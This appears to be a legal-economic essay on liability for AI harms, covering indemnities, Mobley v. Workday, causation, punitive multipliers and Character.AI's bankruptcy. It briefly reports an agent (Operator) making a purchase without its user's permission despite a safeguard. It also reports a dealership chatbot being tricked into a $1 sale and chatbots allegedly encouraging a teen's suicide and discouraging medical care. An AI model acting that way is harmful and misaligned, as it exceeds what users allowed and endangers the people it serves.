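The cap is mutual, but it does not cover indemnities, which are promises to pay for someone else's legal losses. Anthropic indemnifies businesses against claims that its services or their outputs infringe intellectual property. Businesses indemnify Anthropic against outside claims related to use that breaks Anthropic's policies or to their inputs, which include whatever their own customers type. If the injured customer sued the developer directly, the developer could argue that her claim related to her question about the drain, and ask the retailer to pay. That might fail, because courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly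 requires it. The indemnity also excludes claims that arise from the protected company's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of law.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, include a similar indemnity for intellectual property. A business loses this protection if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Neither company promises in these documents to cover a deployer's costs when an output physically injures someone. OpenAI's terms go further than Anthropic's on agents by requiring users to supervise OpenAI's agents and making users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. People who build customised versions of ChatGPT are solely responsible for output based on their content and settings. OpenAI's general liability limits for businesses are in a separate agreement. Some of its limits are very low. For example, its *Merchant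 Feed Terms of Service*, for shops that send it product listings, cap its liability at $1,000.

Making users responsible for agents can leave them with losses from faults that only the developer can fix. In February 2025, according to Haykel, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent such purchases. The reporter could have kept the agent out of his grocery account, but only OpenAI could repair the safeguard. Under today's terms, he would have to argue that the agent did not buy the eggs on his behalf.

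Anthropic's commercial terms also send disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, and waive class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. A business that has lost $300 will rarely pursue the claim alone, so the waiver can remove most of the deterrent against small, widespread losses. Such clauses bind only those who have agreed to them. A federal judge refused to order arbitration in a suit over xAI's SuperGrok subscription renewals because the sign-up page did not display the terms prominently enough, according to an item published alongside Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

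The injured customer has no agreement with the developer, so the developer's cap does not limit her claim. She may have accepted the retailer's terms, but American courts are wary of terms that excuse a business for injuring a consumer. If the gas also drifts next door and injures a neighbour who has accepted neither company's terms, he can sue both for his full loss. The companies' contract can settle which of them pays him, but it cannot reduce what he is owed.

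Ball would give contracts a much larger role. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he suggests that AI systems could negotiate separate terms for each commercial use of an agent. A florist might get more generous protection than a hospital, and the terms could include compensation for outsiders. AI companies that took part would be shielded from tort suits. One reader objected that the hard cases involve people who have no contract with a careless developer. The objection is sound, because the shield would replace an outsider's tort claim with whatever compensation the contracting parties had agreed on. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, and outsiders' protection would then depend on those.

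### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent*. His claims rest on discrimination statutes rather than tort, and the software is designed for hiring, not general use. But the case is a closely watched test of whether a vendor is liable for decisions its software helps customers make.

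The federal statutes cover employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software had a disproportionate effect on protected groups. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent. On Mobley's account, its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

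An agent normally works under someone else's control, yet employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers still have the right of control because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if its software substantially influences the decision, which would exclude the supplier of a plain database. Under that test, a company that built an applicant-ranking tool on a general-purpose model would probably be an agent, but the model's developer probably would not.

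In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let older applicants pursue the age claim together. In June 2026 she ruled on the plaintiffs' claims under California law, holding that Workday's liability under that law would rest on its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in July that Workday had been refused permission for an early appeal on the age claim.

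On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes that could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that employers configured the tools and made the decisions, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

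More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so Workday can test its scoring for bias across many employers, while each employer sees only its own applicants. Holding the vendor liable would give it a reason to run those tests. But the *Mobley* ruling would not apply straightforwardly to tort, because ordinary agency law often makes a company liable for its agent's wrongs, whereas the statutes in *Mobley* make the agent itself liable as an employer.

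### Misuse by users

Sometimes the user is the wrongdoer. In December 2023, users tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. Haykel reports that one of its replies described the offer as legally binding. A court would probably not enforce the deal, because the user knew the dealership did not intend to make it. Moffatt, by contrast, had honestly relied on information from Air Canada's chatbot.

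It is harder to say whether a user's wrongdoing protects the companies from liability to an injured stranger. Lawyers use the term "superseding cause" for a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In 1910 Kentucky's highest court considered a case in which petrol spilled by a railway exploded when a bystander struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if the bystander had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, because the railway could not have been expected to foresee a malicious act.

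Modern courts are less willing to treat deliberate misuse as a complete excuse. They ask whether the misuse was among the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. In 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court revived a design claim against Snap by a couple whose car was hit by a speeding driver. The driver had allegedly been using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed. A lower court had held that Snap had no duty to design against another person's deliberate misuse, but the Supreme Court said the duty depended on whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable.

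Suppose a criminal persuades the hardware retailer's agent to write malicious software, then uses the software against a stranger. The retailer could plausibly say that it never expected this from a tool for answering questions about drains. The developer would have more trouble saying so, especially if it had tested the model for that danger. But Ramakrishnan worries that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

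Contracts can shift this loss too. If the criminal broke Anthropic's usage policy and the stranger sued Anthropic, the indemnity could require the retailer to pay, even if the retailer had known nothing about the breach. That risk gives deployers a reason to watch how people use their agents, but it does little to deter a criminal whom nobody can identify or who has no money.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Committee staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, though Air Canada had tried it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill. Connecticut's narrower rule, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination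 claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Business groups feared that the California draft would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final law expressly allows this evidence, so the retailer and the developer can still blame each other, and the developer can also blame the user. A developer can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, which is close to arguing that the model acted on its own. The law's practical effect will depend on how firmly judges separate those two arguments.

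## Proving causation, and harms spread over many people

Under the but-for test of causation, a careless company is liable only if the victim shows that she would probably have escaped harm had the company taken care. She may be unable to show that the AI made any difference, or that better testing would have changed its behaviour. She may also not know whose model it was.

### A suicide after long chatbot use

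In the Raine case, OpenAI denies that its chatbot caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed the 16-year-old more than 100 times to seek help. He had also told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. If he would have died anyway, the chatbot was not a but-for cause.

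A company can be liable for a user's suicide even if the user had a history of suicidal thoughts. Most injuries have many but-for causes, and a defendant is liable if its carelessness was one of them. Defendants must also take their victims as they find them, so a company cannot escape liability by showing that a healthier user would have survived. Older cases often treated suicide as a superseding cause, but many courts now ask, as they do with deliberate misuse, whether it was among the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless.

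Chatbot cases have an advantage over most suicide cases because a transcript usually exists. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after he asked whether he should kill himself. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the chatbot also allegedly helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. A jury can read such exchanges, but no transcript shows what he would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the central issue in negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

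Even when statistics establish that a product kills people, every victim's family could lose in court. Suppose that 100 people in a large group of vulnerable users would die by suicide each year without a chatbot, and that the chatbot's careless design raises the number to 150. The design has caused 50 deaths, but without further evidence, the chance that it caused any particular one of the 150 deaths is only one in three. A plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, so all 150 families could lose. If the design raised the number to 210, the chance would be 110 in 210, slightly more than half, and all 210 families could win. The company would then pay for 100 deaths it had not caused. Real cases are less extreme because transcripts and medical records help a jury judge whether the design caused a particular death.

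### Medical advice and the missing test

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first claim of harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Winters had spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He then nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. In his lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he says ChatGPT had attributed six weeks of serious symptoms to something else. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a doctor.

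Winters may be able to show fairly easily that the chatbot's advice contributed to his injury. A doctor can testify about what earlier treatment would have achieved, and Winters can testify that he would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had told him to. But if he argues that OpenAI tested its model too little, he must also show that more testing would have prevented the advice. Under this requirement, which lawyers call "tortious-aspect causation", the careless part of the company's conduct must have caused the injury. Showing that OpenAI released a chatbot that gave harmful advice is not enough, because releasing a chatbot is not careless in itself.

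Weil argues that this requirement will defeat many negligence claims against AI developers. The plaintiff must show that the missing test would have revealed the fault, that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back, and that the fix would have worked in this particular conversation. If each step was 75% likely given the one before, the chance of all three is about 42%, so the plaintiff should lose even though each step was more likely than not. If the model is opaque, the plaintiff will struggle to support any of these estimates, because nobody can trace how a different test would have changed one answer. Under the strict liability that Weil prefers, the plaintiff would only have to show that the model had injured her.

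Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced this difficulty before and have often relaxed the rules of proof. One example is the heeding presumption. Plaintiffs can rarely prove that they would have obeyed a warning they never received, so many courts presume that they would have, unless the defendant offers evidence otherwise. Winters could use the presumption to argue that ChatGPT should have told him to see a doctor. But not every state accepts it, and a defendant can use a transcript to rebut it. If Adam Raine received 100 suggestions to seek help and followed none, OpenAI will say that another would have made no difference. The presumption also applies only to warnings, so it would not help a plaintiff show what further testing would have found.

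A federal appeals court went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (Calabresi, 1998). Government doctors had prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine, double the maximum dose. She took it for a month, then took the maximum dose for a little over two months. About four months after she stopped, doctors found she had a rare and fatal lung disease. The government admitted negligence, but the proper dose might have caused the disease too, so the extra 800 milligrams might have made no difference. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, this is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it. The court upheld an award of about $1.03 million to her estate.

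On this reasoning, Winters could argue that leaving a chatbot's medical answers untested is careless precisely because sick people may stay at home, as he did. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls Zuchowicz the most provocative case of its type and observes that lawyers assessing such classifications often have "only intuition, rather than established legal standards". The intuition seems sound for an overdose, since drugs generally become more dangerous as the dose rises. It is less reliable for testing, because a company that ran 5,000 test conversations when a careful one would have run 10,000 has raised the risk by an unknown amount, which may be close to zero.

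Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually return a single verdict covering both carelessness and causation, so strong evidence of carelessness helps the plaintiff on both. In 1962 a federal appeals court awarded full damages after a ship's captain refused to turn back for a missing sailor, even though nobody could show that a search would have found him. Nobody had seen the sailor for more than five hours when the crew noticed he was gone.

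This reply is persuasive for flagrant carelessness, so Weil overstates the difficulty in the worst cases. It helps less when a plaintiff argues that a fairly careful company should have done somewhat more, because the leniency depends on how badly the defendant behaved. Most decisions about an extra round of testing are of this second kind. Relaxed proof is also far from automatic. In 1985 a federal judge in New York ended some veterans' claims over the herbicide Agent Orange because the veterans had no credible evidence that it had caused their illnesses.

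Under strict liability, courts would no longer have to ask what more testing would have achieved, but they would still have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Ramakrishnan suspects that when the evidence is unclear, judges would quietly keep considering how careless the company had been, or might dismiss more cases for lack of causation.

### A cyberattack with an unidentified model

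Suppose criminals use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The model runs on the criminals' own machines, so its developer has no log of their requests, which it could have kept if they had used the model on its servers. The hospital may recover the malicious software and still not know which of several capable models was used to write it. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release, although under negligence a jury may also hold that choice against it.

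Even if the hospital can identify the developer, the developer may argue that the criminals would have carried out the attack without its model. This argument is plausible for a skilled gang and much weaker for amateurs. It becomes harder to rebut as more models gain the same abilities, because each developer can say that the attackers would have downloaded another one.

Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that they had developed cancer because their mothers took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, but they could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court responded by adopting market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980). If the plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each pays in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it did not make the pills in question. A company with 20% of the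 market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million loss. It may well pay a victim it did not harm in any one case, but over many cases it pays for roughly the harm it caused, which is what deterrence requires.

The market-share rule has stayed narrow. In 1985 the court held that a manufacturer with 10% of the national market did not have a substantial share. Three years later it confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so victims cannot recover the shares of companies they cannot sue. Many other states have refused to adopt the rule at all.

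Market-share liability suits AI models poorly. Every company made DES to the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the danger it had created. Open-weight models differ in what they can do and in how well they resist misuse, and people modify them and pass on the copies. A court could count downloads instead, but then a developer with strong safeguards would pay as much as an equally popular one with none, and neither could reduce its share by making its model safer.

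Asbestos cases offer a more flexible approach, which Ramakrishnan considers the most important in practice. Workers had breathed fibres from many companies' products over decades, and most could not show whose fibres had caused their cancer. Courts came to accept evidence that a defendant's product had contributed meaningfully to the exposure. This approach could help a user who had relied on three known chatbots before an injury. It is harder to apply to the hospital, which cannot name any model, whereas an asbestos worker can usually name some of the products he handled.

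### Harms too thinly spread to sue over

Winters and the hospital at least have losses large enough to justify a lawsuit. Weil acknowledged on AXRP that tort law would not work as well if everyone affected by a car's pollution had to sue, and general-purpose AI can also cause small harms to many people.

Suppose a chatbot's poor tax advice costs a million users $20 each. A paying customer's financial loss can be a legal injury, and the company's records may identify the customers, but no lawyer will take a $20 claim. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) describe a passenger whose $50 flight is cancelled and whose lawyer would charge $500. An AI legal adviser charging $10 would make that claim worth bringing, so AI may also make small losses easier to recover. But the passenger has simple facts to prove, while the tax user must discover that the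 advice was wrong and then prove that the company was careless. Amir and colleagues expect the cost of proving carelessness with opaque systems to leave many valid claims unenforced.

People who lose jobs or loans because of biased decisions have a recognised injury, mostly under discrimination statutes rather than tort law. They are harder to identify, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored her or anyone else. Mobley had to infer bias from more than 100 rejections. Lawyers will still take some of these cases, partly because the main employment discrimination statutes let courts order a losing employer to pay the winner's legal fees.

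If AI systems fill the internet with false or worthless text, anyone it defames can sue. Everyone else finds it harder to learn what is true, but tort law gives them no general right to reliable public information. Even if it did, the text would come from many models and users, and each reader's share of the harm would be tiny.

It is no easier to sue over weakened skills. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays may become a worse writer, but she has suffered no physical injury, she chose to use it, and nobody can say how well she would otherwise have written. Courts have rejected similar claims against schools. In 1976 a California appeals court rejected a high-school graduate's claim that his teachers' negligence had left him barely able to read. One reason was that many other things affect whether a child learns. If a doctor loses diagnostic skill by relying on AI and then misses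 a tumour, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, but against the doctor rather than the AI's deployer.

Public institutions may have to spend more staff time on AI-written legal filings, complaints and applications. The cost can be large, and the court system or agency that bears it is an identifiable victim. But many states do not let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services through tort. One possible way around this is public nuisance, a tort that covers unreasonable interference with rights shared by the public. States and cities used it against opioid companies and obtained settlements worth more than $50 billion. However, in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law does not cover the sale of a lawful product.

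Public officials can sometimes sue over harms that private plaintiffs cannot. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and their complaints mention both poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state making that charge usually does not have to prove what each user lost. These suits support the argument that existing law can deal with harm spread over many people, but they rely on public enforcement and on what the company said about its product, so a company that had promised less would be harder to sue for the same damage.

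### Class actions and the Anthropic book settlement

A class action can combine a million $20 losses into a single $20 million case. American federal courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the issues that members share outweigh those that differ between them. This should be easy to show if an AI billing agent overcharges every customer in the same way. But chatbot users ask different questions, receive different answers and rely on them to different degrees. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures, illnesses and medical histories varied so much.

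The suits over suicides and delusions are proceeding separately for similar reasons, though one California judge is managing them together. The court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Focal News put the number at 33 on December 1. Coordination saves money on common questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Each family must still prove causation, which is worth the expense for a death but would not be for a loss of a few dollars.

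Privacy claims fit the class action better. Bernard and Hendrix describe a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data, filed the day before the states' suits. The practice at issue may be much the same for every child. But people who sue in federal court must also show a concrete injury. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled on the claims of 8,185 people whom the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages for the false flag.

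Damages set by statute can make small claims worth suing over, as the largest payment so far shows. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. If each owner could have proved only the loss of a $20 sale, the total would have been less than $10 million. But the US Copyright Act allows the owner of a registered work to claim between $750 and $30,000 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic therefore faced a minimum of about $360 million if it lost on every work, and a theoretical maximum above $70 billion.

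Proof was also unusually simple. The catalogues of the pirate libraries showed which books Anthropic had downloaded, so no author had to show what a model had done to her. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, and the settlement concerned the piracy. It shows that a law written long before AI can make an AI company pay a serious sum, but not that tort law can, because the pressure to settle came from damages that Congress had fixed. No comparable statute fixes damages for each piece of bad tax advice. Fixed damages can also bear little relation to the harm and push a company to settle even a doubtful case.

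### Multiplying damages

In the running example, testing costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. Suppose the deployer is strictly liable but pays in only 30% of cases, because some victims never sue and others fail to prove causation. The three-point reduction in risk is then worth 3% × 30% × $100 million, or $0.9 million, to the deployer, so it skips the test, even though testing would have cut expected harm by $3 million. Reputation could make up the shortfall, since a reputational penalty of about $3.4 million per accident would make testing profitable again.

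Negligence would do better if testing freed the deployer from all liability. An untested product would then cost it 5% × 30% × $100 million, or $1.5 million, more than the test costs. But negligence loses this advantage because the deployer is liable only for harm its carelessness caused. If courts could tell exactly which accidents a test would have prevented, the untested deployer would pay only for those. They account for three of the five percentage points, so testing would again be worth $0.9 million.

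A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed a general remedy in *Punitive Damages* (1998). When a court holds an injurer liable, it should divide the damages by the chance of liability. If q is that chance and h is the harm, the award is h/q, and the expected payment for each accident is q × h/q = h. With q at 30%, the deployer would owe about $333 million after each accident for which it was liable. The test would then be worth the full $3 million to the deployer, which would run it.

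American courts rarely calculate damages this way. The extra money would have to be awarded as punitive damages, which, as Weil noted on AXRP, require malice or recklessness. A deployer that carelessly skipped a test has often shown neither. Juries also usually hear about how badly the defendant behaved rather than how many other victims failed to sue.

The US Constitution also limits the size of the multiplier. In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of a BMW buyer whose new car turned out to have been repainted, which reduced its value by $4,000. BMW had sold about 1,000 such cars, and an Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, roughly the loss on all of them. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, but the Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive. In 2003 the Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be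 constitutional. The deployer's multiplier would pass, because the punitive part of the $333 million would be $233 million, or 2.33 times the compensation. If a company paid for only one harm in 50, the punitive part would have to be 49 times the compensation.

Some judges reason as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. In 2003 a federal appeals court considered the case of two guests bitten by bedbugs at a hotel that had knowingly rented out infested rooms. The court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each guest, although each had received $5,000 in compensation. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when he is caught.

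Estimating q may be the hardest part. Nobody counts the people who never learned that an AI system had harmed them, and the chance of liability differs greatly between harms. A death after months of recorded conversations is likely to lead someone to consult a lawyer, while a slightly wrong tax return is not. Using one multiplier for both would make damages too high for the death and too low for the tax error. Polinsky and Shavell would not increase damages for a conspicuous accident such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because the company had little chance of escaping liability. Even with an accurate multiplier, an award of $333 million will not fully deter a deployer that has only $50 million to lose.

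## Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but a victim can collect only what the company has. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". Shavell gave the problem its standard economic treatment in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, though his earlier model of liability and regulation already contained the central idea. Let A be the company's assets, and let x, h and q stand as before for its spending on care, the harm and the chance of liability. In Shavell's model, the company minimises

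x + p(x) × q × min(h, A)

where min(h, A) is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. A company whose assets fall short of the harm therefore acts as if the harm were only A.

Suppose the deployer in the running example has $20 million, and victims always sue and win. The $1 million test cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points. Since the deployer can lose only $20 million, the test is worth $0.6 million to it, so it skips the test. The test would be worth its cost only if the deployer had at least about $33 million.

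Larger awards do not increase the incentive to take care when the original award would already take everything the company has. A deployer that has $50 million and pays in only 30% of cases gains $0.45 million from testing, whether the court awards $100 million or triples that amount. Reputation has the same limit, because losing customers reduces the value of the same company. The model also implies that care stops rising once the possible harm reaches the company's assets, A, so a company with $5 billion takes no more care against a $200 billion accident than against a $5 billion one.

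Compensation for victims is limited to the assets a court can seize and sell, but deterrence depends on everything the owners stand to lose, which can be much more. A start-up with $20 million in the bank might be worth $1 billion to its investors, and a ruinous judgment would cost them all of it. Such a company has more reason to be careful than its cash alone would give it, but only while its prospects are good.

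### Three safety programmes

Ramakrishnan considers a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in harm. The developer can choose among safety programmes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% with no programme, and that the programmes lower it to 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. Under strict liability, the expected costs, including the programme, are as follows.

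| Programme | Chance of disaster | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| $10 million | 1.5% | $85 million | $3,010 million |
| $50 million | 1% | $100 million | $2,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.5% | $225 million | $1,200 million |

The developer buys the cheapest programme. Society would want the most expensive one, which would lower total expected costs by a further $1.8 billion.

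Negligence can do better because a company that meets the standard of care avoids liability. If the court requires the $50 million programme, the developer will comply, because its cheapest way of breaking the rule costs $85 million. But if the court requires the $200 million programme, which is the best level of care, the developer will buy the $10 million programme instead and accept the risk of being sued. The court would therefore get more safety by requiring the $50 million programme.

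As in the running example, this advantage disappears if the developer pays only for disasters that its carelessness caused. If it bought the $10 million programme instead of the $50 million one, it would be liable for half a percentage point of risk. Its total cost would be $35 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so it would break the rule. Ramakrishnan's case for negligence near insolvency therefore depends on courts being lenient about causation.

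### Gambling when ruin is near

A company close to failure may go beyond neglecting safety and choose a dangerous launch over a safe, profitable one. Suppose a deployer has $20 million and must repay lenders $30 million next year. A careful launch would earn a certain $5 million, all of which would go to the lenders. A rushed launch has a 30% chance of earning $40 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing and causing $100 million of harm. The owners would keep $30 million after repaying the debt if the rushed launch succeeded, and would get nothing if it failed, just as they would after a careful launch.

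On average, the rushed launch is worth $9 million to the owners but costs society as a whole $58 million. In the 1980s, many insolvent American savings and loan associations made similar bets with federally insured deposits.

Managers do not always choose what suits the owners, because they may want another job afterwards. A company that is running out of money may also be unable to pay for an ambitious launch. The danger is greatest when a product is already built and the company only has to decide whether to spend another few months testing it.

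### Which companies are out of reach

Many deployers are start-ups that rent a model, so they can serve millions of people while owning few assets. Some careful companies, as well as reckless ones, could not pay for a serious accident, and a victim may not learn whether a company can pay until she has won her case.

A rich company can also limit its liability by putting its AI agent into a subsidiary with few assets. If a retailer worth $10 billion uses a subsidiary with $20 million, the test in the running example is worth $0.6 million to the group instead of $3 million. American courts usually don't make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes. They treat individual shareholders similarly. One New York man held shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued him personally, but in 1966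 the state's highest court held that dividing a business in this way was not enough to make him liable.

A company cannot always escape liability by moving it to a subsidiary. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy of a subsidiary that Johnson & Johnson had created to hold talc claims, because the parent had promised to fund it and it was not in financial distress. A parent that makes its subsidiary's safety decisions can also be found negligent itself.

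Victims can recover almost nothing from someone who publishes model weights anonymously, however rich that person is. Foreign developers can be nearly as hard to reach. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker could not sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey over a machine that had injured his hand, because the company had not directed its business at that state. Even a claimant who wins in an American court gains little if the developer has no American assets and its home courts won't enforce the judgment. Chinese courts, for example, have rarely enforced American judgments. A deployer that builds a product on such a developer's model may be the only defendant worth suing.

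The largest developers can pay for almost any ordinary accident. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025. At that rate, a $100 million judgment would cost it less than seven hours of profit, a $10 billion judgment about four weeks, and a $200 billion judgment 18 months. It might be able to pay even the largest of these by borrowing. BP, whose profits were much smaller, survived costs of roughly $65 billion after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

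OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for much of their growth with investors' money, so their ability to pay damages is less certain. Anthropic disclosed the $1.5 billion price of its book settlement within days of announcing a $13 billion funding round in September 2025. It could clearly absorb a judgment of that size. It could not so clearly absorb a $50 billion judgment, because new investors would know that their money would go first to earlier victims. Such a company could therefore lose its main source of cash just when claimants needed it.

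### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, is the clearest test so far. It raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and rehired the company's two founders. Much of the money reportedly went to buy out shareholders. Whatever the deal's purpose, it let people who had backed the company's early choices take money out before Garcia sued that October.

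Other families sued over suicides, self-harm and sexual content. After the lawsuits began, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company and Google did not disclose the cost of the January 2026 settlements. The court did not dismiss Garcia's case until October (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

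On October 12, 2026, Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, a procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its inability to generate enough cash. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings describe large legal costs, but also a business that would have been unsustainable even without them.

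The accounts support that reading. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal fees.

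The lawsuits probably made the company harder to rescue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that the company's banker blamed litigation and regulatory trouble for deterring bidders. The same worries could have put off investors who might otherwise have covered its losses for longer. So liability may have affected when the company failed and how much its assets sold for, but the company's costs are enough to explain why it failed.

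Character.AI's behavior as it declined only partly fits the theory of gambling for survival. It moved to cheaper computing, built on open-weight models instead of its own, and added advertising and in-app purchases. But it also restricted teenagers' use of its service, which is the opposite of taking a last risk for growth. Lawsuits, regulators and senators were pressing it to do so, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered most.

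#### What the claimants can expect

Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Employees were among the company's most valuable resources, but a court cannot seize them, and most had left before the sale (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*).

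An auction on December 1 produced two winning bids. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered over $32 million for Character.AI's platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain of its legal claims. Both figures come from Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

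*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) informs users and creditors that the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. If the court agrees, people with old claims will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and the company's remaining cash, not from the buyer. Lenders with security over particular assets are paid first, followed by bankruptcy costs and certain wages and taxes. Injured people normally share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed.

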